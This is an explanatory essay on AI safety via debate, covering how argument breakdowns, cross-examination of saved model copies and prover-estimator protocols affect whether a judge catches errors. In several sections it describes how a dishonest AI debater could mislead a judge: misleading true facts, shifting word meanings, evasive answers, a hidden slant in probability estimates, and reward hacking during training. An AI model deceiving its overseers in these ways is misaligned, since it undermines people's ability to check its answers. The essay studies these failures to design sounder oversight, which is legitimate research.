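These rules determine which branch the debate follows, but the debaters choose the branches. A debater who argues for closing the bridge to lorries could use A's graph by listing its three reasons as subclaims. B's graph takes more work because it contains a complaint against closure, which the debater would have to rebut by claiming that closure wouldn't delay lorry drivers too much.

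| Breakdown | Subclaim the opponent disputes | What the judge ends up deciding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inspectors found cracks in two main beams. | What the inspectors' report says |
| A | The last full repair was in 1988. | What the repair log says |
| A | The detour takes only ten minutes. | How long the detour takes |
| B | The beams may fail under heavy loads. | Whether beams with such cracks can fail under a loaded lorry |
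| B | Closure wouldn't delay lorry drivers too much. | Whether ten extra minutes is too long |

A clerk with the relevant documents and a watch could settle all three of A's disputes. Settling B's takes an engineer and someone willing to weigh safety against drivers' time. If the cracks are real but too shallow to matter, the debater wins with A's breakdown and loses with B's.

A small factual error, such as a repair date that is off by a year, can have the opposite effect. On A's breakdown, the opponent disputes the date and the debater loses, but on B's, the debater can support the claim about the beams with the cracks alone and never mention the date.

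A drew the three reasons as independent, but in the debate they work as if they were linked, because losing on any one of them means losing the whole debate. Even an honest debater is therefore safer leaving out a good reason that might contain a mistake, though a judge who could read everything would want to know about it.

Barnes and Christiano's format gives the opponent some protection, because both debaters present an argument. An opponent who thinks the cracks are harmless can make that a subclaim in the case for keeping the bridge open. The judge will then consider whether the cracks are harmless, but only if the debaters' choices lead to that dispute rather than one about the repair log.

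### How finely a debater cuts the argument

A debater can also change the result by cutting the same argument into larger or smaller pieces. Suppose the judge accepts any subclaim that is more than 0.95 likely to be correct, and a claim depends on eight steps, each with an independent 0.98 chance of being correct. The judge would accept each step as a subclaim, although the chance that all eight are correct is 0.98⁸, or about 0.85.

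| Steps in each subclaim | Chance that the subclaim is correct | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.96 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.92 | Reject |
| 8 | 0.85 | Reject |

If the debater presents single steps, the judge will accept whichever one the opponent picks, but if the debater presents the same argument as two groups of four, the judge will reject either group. By the judge's standard, 0.85 is too low to accept the original claim.

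A judge who knew the argument had eight steps could demand more of each one. For the whole argument to reach 0.95, each step has to reach about 0.994. But people can hardly tell 0.98 from 0.994, and a judge who sees only one branch may not know how many steps the others contain. Barnes and Christiano had this problem with honest arguments. They expanded two correct answers to physics questions into trees of about 30 nodes each, with less than half of each tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater on the smallest subclaims, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

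One remedy is to have the debaters state probabilities, but then the scoring method matters. Suppose a step is 98 per cent likely to be correct, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge checks the step and whoever was closer wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore compare how much probability each debater gave to what turned out to be true. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater scores 0.03 points more than the honest one if the step is correct and 7.6 points less if it isn't, which averages to about 0.12 points less.

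The figure of 0.85 also depends on the steps being independent. If all eight are correct or incorrect together, the chance that they are all correct is 0.98, however the debater divides the argument. Steps can also exclude each other. If someone thinks two subclaims are each 50 per cent likely but knows they can't both be true, multiplying gives 25 per cent for the pair, when the right answer is zero. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, debaters therefore give each subclaim's probability assuming the earlier ones are true, which here means 50 per cent for the first and zero for the second.

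### When finer cutting helps to find an error

So far the judge has only estimated how likely a subclaim is. Suppose instead that one of *n* steps is definitely wrong and the debater presents the steps in groups of *k*. Let d(*k*) be the chance that the judge spots the error when looking at the group that contains it. If somebody picks the group at random, the chance of picking the right one is *k*/*n*, so

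chance of catching the error = (*k*/*n*) × d(*k*)

An opponent who knows where the error lies will always choose the right group, so the chance is simply d(*k*). In the following example the argument has eight steps, and the values of d(*k*) are invented:

| Steps in each group | d(*k*) | Caught by a random check | Caught with an informed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
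| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When an informed opponent chooses what the judge checks, smaller groups of steps help whenever they make the error easier to spot. If the group is chosen at random, halving the group size also halves the chance of picking the group with the error, so it helps only if d(*k*) more than doubles. In the example, d(*k*) triples when the group size falls from eight steps to four, so a random check catches more errors, but it catches fewer with any further reduction.

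The dishonest debater therefore wants large groups of steps against an informed opponent, and often does best with single steps against one who can only guess. Most opponents are probably somewhere in between, and sometimes neither debater can locate the error. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people, many of them members of a university debate team, debated questions about short stories that they had read and the judge had not. In 46 per cent of the cases where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

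The table counts one check whether the judge reads one step or eight. The comparison changes if the judge has time to read only four steps in total. Reading four different single steps, picked at random in four separate debates, would have a 4/8 × 0.90, or 0.45, chance of catching the error. Reading a single group of four would have a 0.30 chance. For a fixed amount of reading, smaller subclaims help whenever they make errors easier to spot, but only if the debaters can repeat the debate.

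Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study this trade-off in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, for a person who checks a claim by one language model, with no opposing debater. In one of their examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule by picking requirements at random, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The picks are independent, so the same requirement can come up more than once. If one of eight requirements fails, each check has a 1 in 8 chance of finding the failure. The organiser would need 23 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting the bad schedule below 5 per cent, so it would be quicker to check all eight requirements once.

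They get a better result for small checks when the task is to verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Under their assumptions, a person who redoes the whole multiplication accepts a wrong product up to 6.2 per cent of the time. Five short random tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time if done correctly, reduce this limit to 3.3 per cent. However, five tests also create more chances for a slip, so a correct product is guaranteed to be accepted at least 91 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the single long check. Each test also examines the whole product, whereas a subclaim covers only part of an argument. The advantage depends on how tiring the long check is, since a long check half as demanding would meet their targets too.

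According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, William Saunders and others tested in 2020 how well people judge a prose argument when each judge sees only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Cutting an argument as finely as possible evidently doesn't guarantee that d(1) is close to 1.

### The hidden step from subclaims to claim

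Splitting a claim more finely also adds inferences that can fail even when every piece is correct. If a debater splits a claim in two and keeps splitting until there are eight pieces, the tree has seven places where two smaller claims have to establish a larger one, and somebody could dispute each of those inferences. If each piece and each inference independently has a 0.98 chance of being correct, the chance that all eight pieces are correct is 0.85, but the chance that the whole tree is correct is 0.74.

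A comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* sets out what debate has to assume about these inferences. ("Factored cognition" means answering a hard question by combining answers to smaller ones.) For every question with a correct answer, there must be a tree of answers in which people can verify each of the smallest answers directly. They must also be able to verify every larger answer, assuming the answers below it are correct, and must never approve a wrong answer based on correct ones. The debaters have to find this tree, so people don't have to find it themselves. The assumption covers every inference in the tree, although the judge rules only on the last dispute.

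Dishonest debaters can exploit this gap. Suppose a debater wants the bridge to stay open and offers three subclaims: no lorry has ever fallen through it, inspectors examined it last month, and it carries two hundred lorries a day. All three are true, and together they suggest that the bridge is safe, but the debater has left out that last month's inspection found the cracks. The opponent knows this but has to dispute one of the three subclaims, and will lose on any of them.

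Barnes and Christiano call this problem "misleading implications". They solve it by adding a question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The opponent can now accept the three facts and dispute what they are supposed to show. The next round is about whether a bridge with that record is safe, and the opponent can bring up what the inspectors found. The same question fixes A's breakdown, because the opponent can accept the cracks, the repair date and the detour and still deny that they justify closure.

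The added question closely resembles the associated conditional, "If the subclaims are true, then the claim is true". Both can be as hard to settle as the original question. The debaters have to support their answers to the added question with new subclaims, which raise another added question. This could continue forever, as in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". In practice it stops when the judge can see without further help that the subclaims support the claim, or when the debate runs out of rounds. The added question therefore lets the opponent challenge the inference, but the judge may still be unable to decide whether the inference holds.

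Who chooses the dispute matters here too. In the busy bridge example, an informed opponent will choose the added question. A random choice among that question and the three subclaims would miss it three times out of four.

Li and colleagues settle the inference before the debate starts by having everybody agree on a rule for working out the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. This is a strict condition for an argument like the one about the bridge, because somebody would have to specify beforehand which combinations of cracks, repairs and detours justify closing the bridge.

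### Evidence that adds up

The simplest such rule is that a claim is true if all its subclaims are true. This works for a proof, where one bad step invalidates the whole argument, but not for a claim that rests on many pieces of evidence, none of them essential.

Li and colleagues use the example of a modelling assumption in social science. Suppose everybody agrees to accept it if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them are correct and support it. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he will find an error about a quarter of the time. Ten such checks would expose her about 95 per cent of the time, even if Bob doesn't know in advance where the errors are.

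If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false paper could overturn the result, and a random check might find it only once in fifty tries. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that her breakdown is too sensitive to single errors. They measure this by its fractional block sensitivity, ρ, and prove that Bob can choose subclaims in a way that gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. With 66 papers out of 99, ρ is about 4. If a claim needs every one of its subclaims, ρ is the number of subclaims, so a random check of a chain with eight links has no better than the 1 in 8 chance above.

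The chance of exposing a false claim shrinks at each level of recursion. A debate three levels deep, with a ρ of 4 at each level, has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing one. About 190 runs would be enough to be 95 per cent sure of exposing it, whereas a full check of three levels, with 99 subclaims under each claim, would involve almost a million judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only request human judgements and has no information about how they relate to one another.

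An honest debater can lose under this protocol even when the evidence supports her. If Alice is right about 65 of the 66 papers, the assumption still passes easily, but she loses the debate if Bob happens to pick the one she got wrong. She can reduce this risk by listing only the papers she is sure of, as long as enough remain for the assumption to pass.

Counting papers also gives each one the same weight, even if ten of them reuse the same data. If any two of A's three reasons were enough to close the bridge, the town could close it because of an old repair and a short detour, even if it had no cracks. Debaters could agree on weights instead, but those weights would settle much of the question before the debate began.

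### What recent experiments asked the judge to decide

In most recent experiments, judges read the arguments and decide about the original answer as a whole, without a debate tree. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge read both debaters' arguments along with short quotations from the story and could end the debate at any point. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, judges did equally well under both arrangements.

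Later studies kept this basic form. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds about whether a factual claim was true, and the judge could question either of them. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also had three rounds before the judge picked a winner. They were instructed not to concede or abandon the statement they were defending.

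More rounds of debate don't necessarily help if the judge can already see the whole answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model that could see the whole solution judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. Removing all the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the opening criticism. This is some evidence against relying on long exchanges, but not against recursion, which is for arguments that are too long for a judge to read.

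Other researchers have used debate in training, where the danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to please the judge without giving better answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate on mathematics problems with training a single model on the judge's scores. With the single model, the scores kept rising while the number of correct answers peaked early and then fell. According to the researchers' summary, debate can reduce this effect. For the single model, the judge is instructed to decide whether the original solution is correct, not whether one step of it is.

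Similarly, *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that debates with more rounds of discussion made the judge's weaknesses harder to exploit on programming, logic and proof tasks. The paper calls these debates "deeper", but the word doesn't refer to levels of a tree.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recursion. In it, two models that disagree about an expert-level question look for the "crux", the premise, inference or smaller question their disagreement depends on. The judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent in a standard debate. But the judge still received the full transcript, and the models could change their answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from one model convincing the other before the judge decided, and that part would show little about whether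 the judge can settle a crux.

An experiment that did use trees had a poor result. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models on reading questions from the same collection Michael and colleagues used. One model, the prover, broke a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimated the probability that each subclaim was true. The prover then chose one subclaim, ideally the one where the estimator was most mistaken, and broke it up again. A stronger model judged the last subclaim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

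In theory, this arrangement should reward honest provers and accurate estimators, but the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that model size isn't the only problem, because training may fail to find the honest strategy even when it would be the best one. They may be right, but the starting model had only a billion parameters, and in tests without training the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The experiment shows that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee good behaviour after training, but it can't show how much better a current leading model would do.

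It also doesn't show how much the breakdown matters, because neither Guan and Hou's experiment nor the whole-transcript studies compare different breakdowns of the same claim. Researchers could measure d(*k*) by planting one error in an eight-step argument and showing judges the steps in groups of one, two, four and eight. They could then keep the claim, evidence, opponent and judge the same, and have debaters defend the claim once with a breakdown like A's and once with one like B's. They would need to repeat each debate several times, since a judge's verdict may vary even when nothing else changes.

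## Holding a debater to one meaning of a subclaim

A debater who has committed to a breakdown can still shift the meaning of its subclaims. If a subclaim has two readings, the debater can wait to see what the opponent disputes and then choose the reading that is easier to defend. The judge sees only the disputed branch and may never notice that the rest of the argument needs the other reading.

### Five primes between 0 and 10

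*Writeup* (2020), an earlier report on Barnes and Christiano's experiments, uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the range at 5 and offers two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and that there are two between 5 and 10. The word "between" leaves open whether 5 belongs to the first range, the second or both.

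| What "between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Does adding the counts give the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | No, 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end | True (2, 3, 5) | False (7) | Yes |
| Only the lower end | False (2, 3) | True (5, 7) | Yes |
| Neither end | False (2, 3) | False (7) | No, 5 is missing |

The argument as a whole fails in every row of the table, but the opponent can dispute only one part of it. If the opponent disputes the second subclaim, the debater says "between" includes both ends, and lists 5 and 7. If the opponent disputes the addition, the debater says "between" includes only the upper end, so no number is counted twice. Either way, the judge finds nothing wrong with the disputed part.

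With numbers, the opponent could just object that "between" is unclear, but prose gives a debater more room to switch meanings. B's subclaim, for example, is that the beams may fail under heavy loads. If "heavy loads" means eighty-tonne cranes, the subclaim may well be true, but it is no reason to ban ordinary lorries. If it means ordinary lorries, the subclaim would justify the ban but may be false. A debater who relies on the bolder claim and retreats to the modest one when challenged is using a motte-and-bailey.

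The researchers ran into the problem in debates about physics. One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, because more of the ice is under water. But the water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, which it doesn't.

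A judge can't rule against every debater who is ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. The rules gave each debater 250 characters for a claim and its supporting arguments, which is too few to define every term. The opponent could explain that the debater had used "the iceberg" in two senses, but judges found such explanations hard to follow. In free discussion, dishonest debaters sometimes pretended not to understand a request for clarification.

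### Questioning a saved copy

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes recalls first wanting debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. That proved impossible, because nobody can anticipate every question an opponent might ask. The solution grew out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar idea in complexity theory. A statement now means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. For an AI debater, there is a way to find out:

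1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The debate continues without the copy, which therefore doesn't know which branch the debate followed.
3. The opponent asks the copy what the statement meant.
4. The opponent uses the answer to decide which part of the argument to dispute, and can quote it to the judge.

This is called cross-examination, a term human debaters also use. In the policy debates that *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes, each speaker questions an opponent once and answers questions once. But human speakers remember everything said so far and can adapt their answers to it.

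In the prime number debate, the opponent asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The opponent then disputes the second subclaim and quotes the answer, and the judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had said that the range includes both 5 and 10, the opponent would have disputed the addition instead. Each row of the table has at least one fault, so the opponent can find something to dispute whichever definite meaning the copy gives.

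The copy could try to avoid this by answering at random. The rules in *Writeup* let the opponent ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the copy gives each of two readings half the time, both will appear in ten answers 99.8 per cent of the time, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. If it gives one reading nine times out of ten, both will appear about 65 per cent of the time. When only one reading appears, the opponent has ten matching answers to rely on.

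Letting the opponent choose which answer to show could also hurt an honest debater. If an honest copy words its answer badly 2 per cent of the time, an opponent with ten answers to choose from has an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one. A fairer rule might be to show the judge how often the copy gave each answer.

A copy may also refuse to commit, for example by replying that neither suggested meaning is right. The opponent can then rephrase the question or show the judge that the debater is evading it. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true also shouldn't be able to rely on it later. The researchers thought this would usually work, but accepted that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They called cross-examination promising in several practical examples, which is weaker evidence than comparing judges' accuracy with and without it.

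The method also assumes that the opponent can predict the debater's answers. The two are copies of one model, but a reader objected that this doesn't guarantee they have the same information, since two copies working on separate puzzles would each focus on their own. The reply was that the debaters would share activations (the model's internal calculations) as well as the trained model.

Sharing so much could also make training erratic. A dishonest debater wants its saved copies to give the answers it needs, but doesn't want its opponent to be able to predict those answers. *Writeup* compares this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Anything that helps a player predict a teammate's move also helps the other team predict it. The researchers suspected that such a game has no stable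 solution for training to settle on.

### Cross-examining people

The researchers couldn't save copies of their human debaters, so they needed a substitute in their experiments. In one version, a debater who is surprised by an opponent's answer can take the debate back to the original statement. The opponent confirms what the statement meant, and they replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

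The other version uses teams of two. Suppose Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of an earlier statement, she can challenge him:

1. Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the point Alice asked about, and answers her question about the statement.
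2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and sees both Bob's answer and his partner's, without being told whose is whose.
3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

Bob's answer should be distinguishable from the other one only if he has adapted it to the later debate. The researchers hadn't tested this version when they published it, and readers soon found problems.

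The most serious problem is that a blind guess is right half the time. A team with a 20 per cent chance of convincing the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50 per cent by making a groundless challenge, even if a wrong guess meant losing at once. Cancelling the challenge when the answers match wouldn't fully solve this, because Alice's partner would still have read the debate, and the team could use challenges to share information. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

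One reader proposed that Alice ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and his partner answer differently. Nobody has to guess, but the reader acknowledged that Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree. Another reader noticed that Bob and his partner could agree to always say yes. The suggested remedies were for Alice to word the question so that "yes" helps her case, or for the organisers to reverse the wording at random, so that one partner hears "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?"

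In their later update, Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler version in which Bob's partner, who has read only as far as the original statement, answers the cross-examination questions in Bob's place. Alice can't win by guessing, and Bob has a reason to write clear notes. But this version puts honest debaters at a disadvantage if their partners misunderstand them.

### Better answers instead of true claims

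Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant without requiring anyone to call the statement simply true or false. Barnes and Christiano give the philosophers' example "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so calling the statement true is wrong, but calling it false may suggest that France has a king with hair.

They therefore had debaters answer questions, and asked the judge which answer was *better*. "France has no king" is a better answer to "Is the King of France bald?" than "yes" or "no". If someone asks whether a bridge is safe, "It is safe for cars but not for lorries" may also be a better answer than "yes" or "no". Debaters support their answers with smaller questions and answers, and an opponent can propose a better answer to any of these questions. The judge can compare answers without a theory of truth or a precise boundary for every word.

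One drawback is that people can disagree about what makes an answer better. A precise answer that is slightly wrong may help the questioner more than a cautious one that is accurate but useless. Some questions also have no good answer until somebody defines their terms. A reader gave the example of whether viruses are alive, and suggested that a debate could end by rejecting the question. But the reader noted that this won't work when someone has to choose between two actions and wants to know which is right.

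The original question can also be ambiguous, and since no debater wrote it, there is no copy of a debater to ask what it means. For the physics problems, a separate person, the question-definer, explained the wording without seeing the debate or the correct answer. For questions in general, a reply to a reader suggested relying on the person who asked the question, but left open whether its meaning could include things that person didn't yet know.

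Some recent researchers avoid the problem by fixing both positions in advance. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, one debater received a true statement and the other a specific false one, partly so that the two couldn't express the same view in different words. But the debaters can still make ambiguous arguments for their positions.

### Cross-examination in theory

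Theorists have studied ambiguity by replacing the prose argument with a long calculation. Suppose each stage is too large for the judge to read. A dishonest debater describes the middle stage vaguely, and the opponent has to say whether the error comes before or after it. The first half of the calculation is correct on one reading of the description, and the second half is correct on another.

With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a saved copy for a particular digit of the middle stage. If the copy answers consistently, the opponent knows which half contains the error and can repeat the process until only one step remains. According to *Writeup*, this extends what debate can settle from PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, a class theorists believe is much larger. But the proof assumes debaters have unlimited computing power.

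*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest debater. "Doubly efficient" means that honest debaters need little more work than solving the problem would take, while the judge needs far less. Under the paper's definition of cross-examination, either debater or the judge can question separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, this can simply mean asking the question again with the earlier messages removed. The judge may also read only selected parts of the debate.

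In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, one debater writes out the whole calculation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of T steps, each debater's work grows in proportion to T × log T, but the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The first debater can't change the meaning of a step later, because every step is already written in symbols that have only one reading.

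Human judgement is less definite, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat it as a probability. In their example, a debater reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude those with clear flaws. For one study, the debater says there is a 75 per cent chance that a person would find such a flaw. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks many people. The debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent, and otherwise loses.

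If nobody disputes the figure, the debaters need a random number to decide whether this study counts as flawed. Each questions a copy of the other to get a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed. Neither debater can rig the result as long as the other's number is random. The debaters use cross-examination here to prevent cheating on the random number, not to settle what words mean.

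The number of human judgements in this version still doesn't depend on the length of the calculation, but it can be very large. It depends on K, which limits how much the final answer can change when human judgements change slightly. If K is 1, a shift of one percentage point in people's judgements moves the final probability by less than one point. Even then, settling a single dispute takes about 20 million samples with the figures used in the proof. Those figures were chosen to make the proof work, so a practical system might need far fewer samples.

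The theory also takes human judgement as the standard of correctness. In slides about the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions that people systematically get wrong as a problem for future research.

### Winning correctly with a slant

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win a debate for the right answer and still use it to influence what the judge believes about something else. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but nobody has debated the cause of the damage.

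Their mathematical version uses the protocol from the caffeine example. The debater estimates each probability honestly, then shifts every estimate slightly up or down, depending on which hidden message it is sending. The opponent has to tolerate small differences, because honest estimates vary too. Holland and colleagues prove that if the shifts are small enough, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. But information about the hidden message builds up over the debate, and the total depends on the number of rounds times the square of the shift.

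With K equal to 1, this result covers only shifts smaller than 0.04 percentage points, and a debate would need millions of rounds to convey much of the message. This trick is therefore unlikely to be a danger in a short debate. The bridge example is more worrying, because a few well-chosen facts could point to neglected maintenance without any false estimate. The theorems don't cover that kind of selection.

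As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let the opponent object to the average shift over many recent rounds. Honest errors tend to cancel out, so averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a steady slant about a tenth as large as a single round can, though the judge has more to check. A debater could probably evade this test by shifting alternate estimates in opposite directions, keeping the average near zero.

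### When the meaning is clear but the judge is misled

A copy's answer records what the debater meant, but the judge can still misread it. If the copy explains that a beam "fails" when it bends further than its design allows, a judge who pictures a collapse may keep that picture in mind. The opponent can question the copy's answer too, but each clarification is more prose that the judge can misread. Two copies of the same model also probably understand most words the same way, so neither may notice that the judge understands them differently.

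In the interview with Filan, Barnes says that researchers can prove things about the structure of the game, but that this leaves open whether a person who sees two answers will choose the right one. Lindahl's annotators marked identical words but summarised them differently, which is a reason to doubt that everyone will.

A breakdown can also be unfair even when every subclaim has a clear meaning. The dishonest arguments described in *Writeup* often divided a problem in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they built their own, so the rules have both sides present a case at the same time. The debater who defended the busy bridge with three true but misleading facts could answer questions about every word consistently. The opponent would learn exactly what the debater meant by saying that inspectors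 had "examined" the bridge, but would still have to persuade the judge that the facts don't show that it is safe.

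## Breakdowns in which no one can locate the error

An opponent can know that a conclusion is false and understand every subclaim, but still not know which subclaim is wrong. In a long argument, the opponent then has to guess which branch to dispute, and will usually pick one that is correct. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their debate rules each blocked a particular trick, but they found no fix for this problem.

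### A number with hidden factors

One example of the problem is a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime.

A calculation can show that a number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding them. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, the remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. Computers can run more reliable tests of this kind on very large numbers. Finding the factors is much harder, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

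The honest debater runs a test and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says the number is prime and offers two subclaims:

1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The dishonest debater picks X so that neither subclaim looks more doubtful than the other. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell which one is false could factor the number by answering the same question about smaller and smaller ranges.

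Taken literally, the example doesn't quite work, because the smaller of two prime factors is always below the number's square root and the larger is always above it. If X is above the square root, the first subclaim must be false, and if X is below it, the second must be. The difficulty of locating the error returns if the debaters consider only possible factors up to the square root, which are enough to decide whether a number is prime.

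The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's reply and say that some step in the proof about the test must be wrong, but that it's impossible to say which. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and any step in the dishonest one will almost certainly be correct too. A judge with time to check enough steps to notice the difference wouldn't need a debate, because the debaters could write out both arguments in full.

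Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic. A judge might realise that checking a proof is much easier than searching for factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means more. They worry more about arguments that look alike.

### The physics debates

As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could give an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to every physics question they were studying, including those about a floating iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, neither half of the argument looked more likely to contain the error, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it short of reading every node.

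The honest arguments were long too. Besides the two half-finished trees of about 30 nodes, another had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a claim small enough to judge. In the half-finished trees, the debaters' probabilities for the smallest claims differed by at most about four percentage points (96 per cent against nearly 100), so judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater. The writer of one honest tree expected to lose if the judge looked at a particular node, because that node needed evidence the writer hadn't planned to quote.

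An argument that doesn't match how the debater reached the conclusion may be obfuscated, but honest experts also often reach a conclusion by intuition and then have to build a longer argument that a layperson can follow. A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the honest debater's reasons for thinking so might be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy but be unable to prove it to a judge.

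The evidence comes from a small group of debaters, and nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. Even so, the result undermined an earlier hope that debaters could work through arguments far too large to write out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would expose a false conclusion. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false.

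### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* builds on the second possibility. The opponent no longer has to find the false subclaim, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. One debater, Alice, is the prover, who breaks up the claim. The other, Bob, is the estimator. In the July 2026 version, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
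2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule turns these marks into a result for the current claim. Alice gains points if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.
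5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The number of points is the difference between the result (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows each round. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small bonus if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

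Step 4 tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. If he gives a claim a 20 per cent probability but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 70 per cent, Alice can gain from having said that 20 per cent was too low.

Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime, and claims that none of ten ranges up to its square root contains a factor. Bob knows from a primality test that one of the ranges does. He gives her answer a probability of zero and says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, each equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from them.

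Each subclaim now has a probability of 90 per cent. Suppose, for simplicity, that a judge can search whichever range Alice picks. If she says 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it is too high. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the right range himself, and would have lost nine times out of ten.

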